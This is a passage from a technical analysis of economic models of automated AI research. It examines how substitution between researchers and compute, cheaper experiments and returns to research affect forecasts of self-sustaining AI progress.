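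With Davidson's equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research input about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0. The exact value of ρ therefore starts to matter somewhat earlier than he suggests. He says that within his preferred range it makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

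Past growth in the two inputs is also evidence against strong complementarity between labor and *raw* compute. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of researchers by three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs mattered equally today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that one percent more researchers would have added only about 0.02 percent to research input, which is hard to believe. Davidson accepts this argument against the raw measure but considers it much weaker against the frontier-relative one, because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown nearly that much.

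### When better algorithms raise the ceiling

Davidson's other reply is that the ceiling itself moves as experiments get cheaper. With pass-through κ and a weight of ε on compute, it becomes

$$R_{\max} = \varepsilon^{1/\rho}A^{\kappa}K.$$

At ρ = −0.2, a hundredfold increase in *A* raises Davidson's ceiling from 32 to 320 if κ = ½ and to 3,200 if κ = 1.

This is a ceiling on research input, but the same rise in *A* also makes further ideas harder to find. The maximum growth rate of *A* is proportional to $A^{\lambda\kappa-\beta}$. With λ = β = 1 and κ = ½, a hundredfold rise in *A* allows ten times the research input but makes each unit of input a hundred times less productive. The maximum growth rate therefore falls from 32 times today's rate to about 3 times. Reducing the compute needed per experiment raises the maximum growth rate over time only if λκ is greater than β.

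### Estimating σ from what laboratories buy

All of these ceilings depend on σ being below 1, and manufacturing data are weak evidence that this holds for AI research. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ using data from AI companies. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace labor with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher.

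Let *w* be the wage and *p* the price of a FLOP. A company that wants a given amount of research input at the lowest cost chooses

$$\log\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\log\frac{w}{p}.$$

If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company doubles its compute per researcher at σ = 1, leaves it unchanged at σ = 0, and multiplies it by six at σ = 2.58.

For the frontier-relative measure, the company buys near-frontier experiments instead of FLOP. Each one costs more as the frontier run *T* grows, which adds a term:

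$$\log\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\log\frac{w}{p} + (1-\sigma)\log T.$$

Whitfill and Wu fitted both equations to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with a separate constant for each company. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that AI systems did no research labor before 2025.

The figures required a good deal of guesswork. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who don't do research. Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at cloud rental rates for the chips each company probably had. They took training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models, adding up each company's models for the year. If a company released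 nothing major, they repeated its figure from the previous year. They set research compute at one third of training compute throughout.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
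| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. σ can't be negative in the model, but −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The estimate using raw compute implies that labor and compute replace each other easily.

If researchers became more productive for some unrelated reason, their wages and their use of compute might both rise. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the wage variation that follows local pay for skilled workers (last row). This barely changed the raw estimate.

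The standard errors in the table are probably too small, since Whitfill and Wu grouped the observations by company and had only four companies. When they also simulated errors in the underlying data, the standard errors of the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The raw estimate is still more than two standard errors above 1, but the estimate for 2020 onwards is not, and those years probably reflect how laboratories work now better than earlier years do.

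### Why the estimates disagree

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the same spending can support opposite conclusions. Over several years, wages double relative to the price of a FLOP, the number of researchers doubles, and frontier training runs grow 16-fold. Experiment compute also grows 16-fold because it is always a third of training compute.

Compute per researcher has then risen eightfold, or three doublings, in response to one doubling of the relative wage. That gives σ = 3, so an economist using raw compute concludes that labor and compute are substitutes.

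Under the frontier-relative measure, a near-frontier experiment uses 16 times as many FLOP as before, each at half the price relative to wages, so it is eight times as expensive relative to a researcher. The laboratory runs the same number of experiments with twice the staff, so experiments per researcher have halved. It kept paying for the more expensive experiments because researchers couldn't replace them. The relative price of an experiment doubled three times while experiments per researcher halved only once, which gives σ = 1/3.

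When σ is estimated from trends alone, the assumption about research compute guarantees this reversal. If experiment compute is a constant fraction of *T*, and *T* grows faster than the relative wage, then a raw σ above 1 always comes with a frontier-relative σ below 1, because both occur when compute per researcher grows faster than the relative wage. The disagreement is therefore little evidence that laboratories face both kinds of substitution.

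The main frontier-relative estimate also uses variation around the trends, but it has a related problem. With *K* equal to *T*/3, log *T* appears on both sides of the equation, and headcount is the only quantity left to explain. An estimate near zero then means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount hardly varied with the relative wage. This is evidence about hiring, but not about how many experiments the companies ran. Having log *T* on both sides also helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

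Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes a lot. This test would be more persuasive with separate data on research compute, because when *K* is calculated from *T*, any error in a company's training figure affects both sides of the equation and makes *T* look more important than it is.

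Better data could change the estimates substantially. If experiment compute in the simplified case had grown 32-fold instead of 16-fold, the raw σ would be 4 and the frontier-relative σ would be 0. If it had grown eightfold, the raw σ would be 2 and the frontier-relative σ would be 2/3. The frontier-relative estimate would still imply that researchers and compute are complements, but a σ of 2/3 allows a much higher ceiling than a σ near zero.

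The assumption that companies minimize costs is also doubtful. Anthropic got some of its compute through a partnership with Amazon, at prices that may not match the market's. Employees at the leading companies receive much of their pay in shares, which have risen enormously in value. A fast-growing company may also stop hiring because it can't train new staff fast enough, whatever their salaries. These constraints tightened as the industry grew, so a separate constant for each company doesn't correct for them.

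*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which forecasts the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, also uses a constant ratio of experiments to training. Its main model treats experiment compute as the only research input. Adding labor in the Cobb-Douglas form changes the result little, with halved compute growth reducing growth in task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. Under the frontier-relative measure, however, a slowdown that affected training and experiments equally would not reduce research input, because the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same. Task length would still grow more slowly because training runs would be smaller.

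### Better algorithms on both inputs

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when automated research would lead to explosive progress with a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, while experiment compute stays fixed in FLOP. If labor and compute are substitutes, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, which they write as φ + λ > 1. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, λ is multiplied by the weight on labor. If labor and compute are complements, acceleration requires β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as *A* grows. They consider this fairly implausible, since even a fixed staff of humans would then produce an explosion.

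Davidson objected that a doubling of software efficiency doubles both inputs, because the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. If $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the compute that runs the AI researchers, his version of the equation is

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}F(AK,\,AK_{\text{inf}})^{\lambda},$$

where *F* is the formula that combines the inputs. Every constant-elasticity formula has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles the output. *A* therefore comes out in front:

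$$F(AK,\,AK_{\text{inf}}) = A\,F(K,\,K_{\text{inf}}).$$

Since the chips are fixed, $F(K, K_{\text{inf}})$ is a constant, and

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The value of σ, which measures how easily experiments and researchers can replace each other, doesn't matter because the ratio between them never changes. In the exchange, Davidson first gave the condition as φ > 0, which is equivalent when λ = 1.

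Whitfill and Wu agreed, provided that the same algorithmic progress helps both experiments and AI researchers. They added that *A* would cancel out of the frontier-relative measure unless the laboratory froze its frontier.

With partial pass-through, experiment compute grows as $A^{\kappa}$ while labor grows as *A*. The table below gives the long-run conditions for acceleration on fixed chips, where ε is the Cobb-Douglas weight on compute. The middle row is a new calculation that connects Whitfill and Wu's result to Davidson's.

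| Pass-through | Complements | Cobb-Douglas | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (Whitfill and Wu) | β < 0 | β < (1 − ε)λ | β < λ |
| κ between 0 and 1 | β < κλ | β < (1 − ε + κε)λ | β < λ |
| κ = 1 (Davidson) | β < λ | β < λ | β < λ |

κ determines the long-run outcome if researchers and compute are complements, because labor eventually becomes so plentiful that research grows only as fast as the compute needed per experiment falls. If the two are substitutes, κ makes no difference in the long run, because abundant AI researchers can make progress without extra experiments.

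### Separate efficiencies for experiments and AI labor

Since training and inference may not get cheaper at the same rate, Davidson also proposed a model with two technologies. Let $A_E$ be the efficiency of experiments and $A_L$ the efficiency of AI labor. Both improve through the same research input:

$$g_{A_E} = \theta_E A_E^{-\beta_E}R^{\lambda}, \qquad g_{A_L} = \theta_L A_L^{-\beta_L}R^{\lambda}, \qquad R = F(A_E K,\,A_L K_{\text{inf}}).$$

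Each technology has its own returns to research, $r_E = \lambda/\beta_E$ and $r_L = \lambda/\beta_L$.

If the inputs are complements, the technology that improves more slowly determines how fast research input grows in the long run. If that technology is experiments, *R* grows in proportion to $A_E$, so $g_{A_E}$ is proportional to $A_E^{\lambda-\beta_E}$, and the efficiency of experiments accelerates only if $r_E$ is above 1. If it doesn't accelerate, the efficiency of AI labor can't either, because research on AI labor depends on the same scarce experiments. The conclusion of the exchange was that acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1, except in the unlikely case that ideas for making AI labor more efficient get easier to find.

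If the inputs are substitutes, research grows with the faster technology, so one return above 1 is enough. The Cobb-Douglas case falls in between. On a path where the two growth rates stay in proportion, the equations require the weighted average of the returns to exceed 1:

$$\varepsilon r_E + (1-\varepsilon)r_L > 1.$$

With returns of 2 for AI labor and ½ for experiments, and a weight of 0.7 on experiments, progress would accelerate if the inputs were substitutes and slow down if they were complements. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the weighted average return is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95, just below the threshold for acceleration.

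On the same path, κ is the ratio of the two returns, $r_E/r_L$. The working value of ½ would mean that research on making experiments more efficient yields half as many doublings as research on making AI labor more efficient. If experiments and AI labor are complements, $r_L$ would then have to exceed 2 before both technologies could accelerate.

A laboratory might try to avoid the bottleneck by moving researchers to the lagging technology, but the equations above don't allow this because the same *R* drives both technologies. In practice, a laboratory short of experiments would have a strong reason to work on reducing the compute each one needs, so the model may overstate the bottleneck if $r_E$ is below 1 only because the laboratory has neglected that work.

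### The returns have to use the same measure

Davidson's condition requires an *r* above 1 instead of requiring that ideas get easier to find. Several estimates of *r* are around or above 1, so the condition looks easy to meet. As in the Cobb-Douglas case, however, β has to come from data that adjust compute the way Davidson's equation does, and an estimate of φ from raw compute is too high for that equation.

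When researchers and compute are complements, the choice of κ still matters after this correction. One example uses λ = 1, ρ = −0.2, a weight of 0.7 on compute and an optimistic raw *r* of 5. If that *r* was estimated from steady past growth, every row of the table fits the past equally well. Automated research also then starts out accelerating at the same rate in every row, with each doubling of *A* taking about 7 percent less time than the one before.

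| κ in both the estimate and the forecast | β that fits past data | Rise in *A* before the acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | about 15-fold |
| ½ | 0.55 | about 700,000-fold |
| 1 | 0.90 | no end |

With κ = 0, AI researchers soon have too few experiments to work with, and labor contributes less and less until the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs it. With κ = ½, experiments grow fast enough to delay this for a very long time. With κ = 1, the ratio of the two inputs stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that a self-sustaining acceleration can end when the strength of the feedback changes, and that even a temporary one would be notable.

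A forecaster who used the raw β of 0.20 and assumed full pass-through would get a much more dramatic result, with each doubling taking only 57 percent as long as the last.

The OpenAI inputs that Ho and Whitfill collected, with a raw *r* of 0.96, don't produce an acceleration for any κ. If labor and compute are complements, each doubling of *A* eventually takes 2.07 times as long as the last under the raw measure, 1.84 times with κ = ½ and 1.64 times with κ = 1. The last figure is the same as under the Cobb-Douglas form, so full pass-through removes the extra slowdown that complementarity causes, but it leaves the threshold for the raw *r* at about 3.3. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that fixed compute must stop an acceleration, but it isn't enough to show that an acceleration will happen.

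### Re-estimating σ with cheaper experiments

If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the raw estimate of σ is also wrong, because it leaves out most of the fall in their price. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged this in the exchange and refitted the equation, assuming that *A* doubled every eight months, based on an Epoch AI estimate. This gave a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10, a result that also appears among the robustness checks in their paper. The frontier-relative estimate hardly changed, at −0.13.

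The estimated elasticity seems to change a lot, from strong substitutes to nearly Cobb-Douglas, or perhaps slight complements. The paper describes its robustness checks as qualitatively similar, with substitutes in every version that uses compute, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which indicates complements.

However, the equation behind the new estimate seems to lack a term. If the research input is *F*(*AK*, *L*), the company in effect buys *AK* units of experiments at a price of *p*/*A* each. The cost-minimizing choice is

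$$\log\frac{AK}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\log\frac{wA}{p}.$$

Moving log *A* from the left side to the right gives

$$\log\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\log\frac{w}{p} + (\sigma-1)\log A.$$

Whitfill and Wu's equation in the exchange includes *A* in the price of compute but leaves the quantity in raw FLOP. In effect, it has σ log *A* where it should have (σ − 1) log *A*. The table note in their paper also mentions a change only in how they calculated compute prices.

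Suppose that in the simplified case *A* also rose fourfold, or two doublings, over the same years. Adjusted compute per researcher then rises by five doublings instead of three, and the relative wage rises by three instead of one, so σ is 5/3. Adjusting only the price leaves compute per researcher at three doublings, which gives σ = 3/3 = 1.

A rough correction of the published estimate is possible with the same reasoning. It is a new calculation rather than a result from Whitfill and Wu, and it uses only average trends. *A* grew by 1.5 doublings a year under their assumption. For the raw estimate to be 2.58 and the price-only estimate 0.89, the relative wage must have grown by about 0.8 doublings a year and raw compute per employee by about 2.05. Adding 1.5 to both gives

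$$\sigma \approx \frac{2.05+1.5}{0.79+1.5} \approx 1.5.$$

Adding the same positive number to the numerator and denominator of a fraction above 1 brings it closer to 1 but never below it. A correct adjustment should therefore leave σ between 1 and 2.58, whatever the exact trends, and 0.89 is outside that range. With κ = ½, *A* would add only 0.75 to each trend, and σ would be about 1.8.

The actual regression also uses differences between companies and between individual years, so the corrected figure could differ somewhat from 1.5. Whitfill and Wu have posted their main data file, so anyone could rerun the regression with the extra term. Unless their calculations used a different equation from the one they wrote down, 0.89 is not good evidence that labor and adjusted compute are complements.

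A σ of 1.5 would still rest on research compute that nobody observed. It would also describe a period when compute per human researcher rose steadily, whereas automation would steadily reduce compute per researcher. Compute might substitute easily for labor even if labor does not substitute easily for compute. A laboratory can replace careful thought with a broad automated search when chips are cheap, but more thought might not replace the last experiments when chips are scarce.

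Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve on this kind of evidence, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ. A laboratory could, for example, randomly give some research teams half their usual compute and others twice as much, vary how many AI agents they may use, and compare their progress. If the laboratory also recorded the size of each run and the capability of the resulting model, the same trial could estimate σ for FLOP, for experiments at a fixed capability, and for near-frontier experiments.

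## What published estimates of the returns assume

Without results from such trials, forecasters estimate *r* from past data, and the estimate depends on what they count as research input. Some count only researchers, while others also count compute, measured in dollars or FLOP. Leaving compute out can make a forecast badly wrong when chips are held fixed, but counting it without adjusting for better algorithms does no harm as long as the forecaster doesn't introduce the adjustment later.

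### The method and its limits

Later estimates for AI software draw on the methods that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out. They call the shortcut $g_A/g_R$ the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. With better data, an economist can solve the idea production function over a period without assuming steady growth:

$$A(t_2)^{\beta} - A(t_1)^{\beta} = \beta\theta \int_{t_1}^{t_2} R(t)^{\lambda}\,dt.$$

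When λ = 1, the integral is the cumulative research done between the two dates. Once *A* is far above its starting level, each doubling of cumulative research produces 1/β doublings of *A*. Some estimates therefore define *r* in terms of cumulative research instead of research per year. The two definitions agree under steady growth.

Each pair of dates gives one equation. Since λ, β and θ are all unknown, an economist needs the value of *A* on at least four dates, even with noiseless data. With fewer dates, the estimate must rely on prior assumptions about the parameters.

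Erdil and colleagues tested the method on US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Their input series, taken from Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, is spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, which converts dollars into a number of researchers. Productivity grew 1.41 percent a year and this input grew 5.15 percent, so the naive *r* is 0.27. A full statistical fit gave about 0.25. But the two series rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that the 67 annual figures held only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones would.

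The fit also couldn't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research input had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues report that this result is common, and that often no candidate input series explains the output significantly better than a model without inputs.

Under the Cobb-Douglas form, even perfect records could not show whether raw or adjusted compute is the right measure. The records for AI are short and noisy, so a statistical fit may not even show whether compute belongs in the research input. Economists have to decide that from what they know about how research works. Erdil and colleagues give the growth of computing resources for experiments as an example of an input that a study of software progress might miss.

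### Counting only researchers

One published estimate of the returns to AI research covers computer vision, where the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research input was the number of people who had published work touching on both computer vision and deep learning, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. The median estimate of the returns, *r*, was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

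This input series contains no compute in any unit. The omission probably makes *r* too high, because researchers had far more computing power in 2022 than in 2012, and the progress that came from it is attributed to them. Counting researchers narrowly may make *r* too low. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow count in a new field grows quickly because it starts near zero. Deep learning was new to computer vision in 2012, so many people added to the count later may already have been working on vision with older methods. If a broader count had grown half as fast, *r* would have been about twice as high.

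The effect of leaving out compute depends on how fast it grew. If experiment compute grew *m* times as fast as the number of researchers, in log terms, and has a weight of ε, then

$$r_{\text{raw}} = \frac{r_{\text{researchers}}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon m}.$$

The rough estimate discussed earlier is that AI experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and the number of researchers by three or four, so *m* is at least 2. The table applies *m* = 2 and the running example's weight of 0.7 to the vision estimate. Every row except the first is a new calculation. The last two columns assume that chips are fixed, that λ = 1 and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*.

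| Research input | *r* | Feedback ratio | Length of each doubling of *A* relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.82 |
| Researchers and raw compute | 0.82 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| Researchers and adjusted compute, κ = ½ | 0.64 | 0.42 | 1.88 |
| Researchers and adjusted compute, κ = 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.88 |

Counting compute as a research input changes the forecast from acceleration to slowdown, because growth in the number of chips helped past research and stops when that number is fixed. Also adjusting compute for better algorithms lowers *r* further but does not change the forecast.

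The weight of 0.7 comes from AI companies, and academic vision groups presumably spend a smaller share of their money on compute. With a weight of 0.3, the feedback ratio would be 0.75, and progress would still slow down. With a weight of 0.7, progress would accelerate only if compute had grown less than about a sixth as fast as the number of researchers.

A forecaster who uses the frontier-relative measure and believes the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant could still accept a feedback ratio of 1.4 under the Cobb-Douglas form. But a count of authors isn't evidence about the size of experiments.

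### From researcher counts to a range for AI

Forethought's report on automated AI research starts from the vision estimate and adds others. Erdil and colleagues' central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. Forethought gives these less weight than the vision result because the chess engine and the two kinds of solver mostly don't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than compute.

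The report also makes its own estimate for algorithms in general. For problems with very large datasets, the median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year over several decades. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7 percent a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. Forethought warns that the assumptions are questionable. One weakness is that the estimate compares the output of researchers worldwide with input from the United States alone. It also leaves out compute, though this may matter less for algorithms designed largely by mathematical reasoning.

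Forethought suggests that *r* could be up to twice as high, because post-training and techniques that let models run faster multiply the gains from better training algorithms. The evidence for this is an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold annual gain from better algorithms. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency miss, could plausibly double *r* again.

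If both gains are real, *A* grows twice as fast in log terms, but *r* doubles only if the growth rate of research input is unchanged. Post-training is newer than pretraining, and its staff and compute have probably grown faster. An estimate that counts post-training gains in the output should also count those resources in the input, which would reduce the allowance.

The result is a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought points out that this isn't far from the estimates for computer hardware, where an earlier report by Davidson found an *r* of about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. But the hardware estimates used inflation-adjusted research spending as the input, which includes the cost of experiments, and Forethought acknowledges that much of the growth in that spending went to more expensive experiments instead of more researchers. The software estimates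 count people, so the similarity between the two ranges means little.

### Halving the estimate for fixed chips

Forethought acknowledges that growing compute may have caused much of the past progress. It therefore lowers its best guess of the returns to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays constant. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the higher end applies if methods that need little compute, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools, can produce large gains.

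This correction is a judgment, with no calculation behind it. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the right correction is to multiply the researcher-only *r* by the share of past input growth that came from researchers:

$$\text{feedback ratio} = r_{\text{researchers}} \times \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon m}.$$

Halving *r* would be correct if compute and researchers had contributed equally. With the inputs in the table, researchers contributed only 18 percent, so a range of 1 to 4 becomes 0.18 to 0.71. With the OpenAI inputs that Ho and Whitfill collected, researchers contributed 24 percent, so the range becomes 0.24 to 0.97. Both ranges are below 1, whereas Forethought's corrected range extends well above it.

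Forethought also relies on the compute needed per experiment falling so that progress can continue. It says in a footnote that a shortage of compute would stop progress only if the number of experiments needed rose faster than the compute per experiment fell, but concedes that useful experiments might need larger and larger models.

But the *r* of 1 to 4 already includes the net result of that race in past years, so cheaper experiments can't also be a reason to make the correction smaller. (They can be a reason to doubt a hard compute bottleneck, where the Cobb-Douglas form doesn't hold.)

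This double count can be large. If a forecaster corrected properly for raw compute and then also adjusted in full for experiments needing less compute, the range of 0.18 to 0.71 would become 0.59 to 2.35. That is close to the 0.5 to 2 in Forethought's report, though the match may be a coincidence, since Forethought doesn't explain how it chose its numbers.

Other arguments in the report are stronger. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the weight on labor already includes the benefit of better-designed experiments. But automated researchers might also move to methods that need little compute, such as improving prompts and tools, and this would change the weights. Past data can't include a change that happens only after automation, so a forecaster can add it without double-counting, though its size is hard to know.

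Forethought also notes that a more sophisticated analysis could separately estimate the effects of researchers and compute on progress. On the evidence it had, it put the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration at 30 to 60 percent, assuming constant hardware and no social obstacles. The simple calculation above would support a lower probability, unless research moves away from large experiments or the frontier-relative measure is right.

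### A threshold in points of capability

Cunningham and colleagues include compute from the start. For their calibration, they assume that staff at frontier laboratories grows about threefold a year and that experiment compute does too. The second figure comes from the 3.3-fold annual growth in the capacity of the world's AI chips, so it is a raw measure. They also assume that *A* triples each year. Hence

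$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1.$$

Because staff and compute grow at the same rate, the result doesn't depend on their weights. Small changes to the assumptions also have little effect on it. With 3.3-fold growth in compute, two- to threefold growth in staff and a weight of two thirds on compute, *r* is between 0.95 and 1.07.

A larger risk is that a leading laboratory's experiment compute may not grow in line with the world's chips. If that compute grew fivefold a year, *r* would be about 0.76. The calibration also leaves out the compute used to run AI researchers, because nobody outside the laboratories knows its share of spending.

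To connect algorithms with research, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as compute, so a doubling of *A* adds about 4.5 points. (If better algorithms help less when training compute is fixed, as their own appendix on scale suggests, the 6.5 is too high for a fixed-chip forecast.)

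Let *x* be the gain in research input, in log terms, from one more point on the index. A self-sustaining acceleration then requires

$$r \times 6.5x > 1,$$

or *x* above 0.154 when *r* = 1. In other words, a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

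Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. They assume that AI gave engineers roughly no benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is equivalent to 9 percent per point, compounded. They therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

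### Testing the threshold

The calibration is consistent because it uses raw compute for *r* and adds no feedback from better algorithms reducing the compute that experiments need. The following test is a new calculation that includes this feedback and gives experiments a weight of two thirds.

As in the earlier calculations, adjusting for a pass-through of κ raises 1/*r*, here from 1 to 1 + κε, and adds κε to the feedback. The condition becomes

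$$\frac{6.5x + \kappa\varepsilon}{1+\kappa\varepsilon} > 1.$$

The κε on each side cancels, leaving 6.5*x* > 1, as before. The threshold changes only if the forecaster makes one adjustment without the other.

| Where the forecaster counts cheaper experiments | Threshold at κ = ½ | Threshold at κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither in *r* nor in the feedback | 15% | 15% |
| In both | 15% | 15% |
| Only in the feedback | 10% | 5% |
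| Only in *r* | 21% | 26% |

At full pass-through, counting the reduction in compute per experiment only in the feedback lowers the threshold to about 5 percent. The observed gain of 9 percent exceeds that, so the conclusion reverses even though nothing about the laboratories has changed. The reversal requires κ to be at least about 0.66. At the working value of ½, the threshold is 10 percent, and the observed gain falls just short.

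The frontier-relative measure could justify the 5 percent threshold. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, research input grew only through staff, so *r* would be 3 and the threshold would be 1/(3 × 6.5), or about 5 percent.

### How solid the 9 percent is

The comparison also changes if the engineers' fourfold gain describes their own productivity, because it then applies only to the labor part of research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gain in research output tends to be smaller than the gain in human tasks for this reason, but they don't reduce the 9 percent accordingly. With a weight of one third on labor, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises research input by a factor of about 1.6, or 3 percent per point, which would be below even the double-counted threshold of 5 percent.

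The fourfold figure may itself be too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points, before adjusting for the weight on labor.

Other uncertainties make an acceleration more likely. The threefold growth in *A* is an estimate for pretraining alone, while the index scores finished models, which also benefit from post-training. The highest estimate for all of training, tenfold a year, would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. The 9 percent would then exceed the threshold without any double counting, but the 3 percent would not. The lower estimate for all of training, 3.5-fold, would put the threshold at 13 percent.

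The 9 percent is also an average over all 16 points. If most of the fourfold gain came with the last 8, the recent figure would be close to 19 percent per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to strengthen, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their paper provides enough information for a check that doesn't rely on surveys. If AI labor depends on both model capability and inference compute, the gain in research input per point equals the share of research spending that goes to this inference multiplied by an exponent γ, which measures how well higher capability replaces additional inference compute. Earlier work on trading training compute for inference compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3.

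A laboratory would therefore have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15 percent per point, and at the low end of γ even the whole budget would fall slightly short. If AI labor took over the entire third of spending that doesn't go to experiments, the gain would be 5 to 10 percent per point, which is below the consistent threshold but near or above the double-counted one.

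The values of γ are out of date and combine results from two studies of different tasks and models. The check also leaves out any fall in the cost of running a model of given capability. Laboratories could replace much of this guesswork by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help set the weight on compute, but managers would have to specify whether they would use the extra compute for more experiments or larger ones.

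## What simulation models of automated AI research assume

A forecaster who uses an estimate of the returns in a simulation has to decide again how experiments use compute. If that decision doesn't match the data behind the estimate, the simulation counts the compute that better algorithms save in experiments twice or not at all. To check a model, a reader needs to know which unit its equations use for experiment compute, which research input was used to estimate its returns, and whether *A* multiplies experiment compute as the simulation runs.

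### Compute as the only input

The simplest case is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, in which experiment compute is the only research input:

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}K^{\lambda}.$$

*K* is measured in FLOP. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from OpenAI's spending on research and development compute and convert dollars to FLOP by estimating which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how intensively it used them. They leave out labor because compute may be the main bottleneck and because the omission simplifies the link between chips and progress. They call this assumption contestable and note that it rules out self-sustaining acceleration, since automated researchers' work has no effect in an equation without labor.

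The model forecasts time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate $g_K$, and one percent more effective training compute lengthens the horizon by *e* percent, the horizon grows at

$$g_H = e\,(g_K + g_A) = e\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_K.$$

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate *e* at about 0.454 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and take 0.95 for λ/β from Ho and Whitfill. With these values, the horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute, which is close to OpenAI's historical ratio.

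Now suppose that better algorithms make experiments cheaper at the full rate, so that *AK* replaces *K*. With a new exponent β′, the equation becomes

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta'}(AK)^{\lambda} = \theta A^{-(\beta'-\lambda)}K^{\lambda}.$$

The record still implies 0.95 doublings of *A* for each doubling of chips. Fitting the new equation to that record gives $\lambda/(\beta'-\lambda) = 0.95$, so the returns λ/β′ fall to 0.49. The forecast stays the same because β′ − λ equals the old β. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of *A* eventually halves in both versions and takes equally long to settle.

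Using the returns value from one version in the other's equation would produce an obvious error. The raw value of 0.95 in the adjusted equation would give 19 doublings of *A* for each doubling of compute, and modeled time horizons would grow about ten times as fast as they did. The adjusted value of 0.49 in the raw equation would make them grow about 24 percent more slowly than they did.

The published forecast multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. It avoids both errors because it never uses the returns separately. Under OpenAI's spending projections, this method moves the forecast date for AI systems that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

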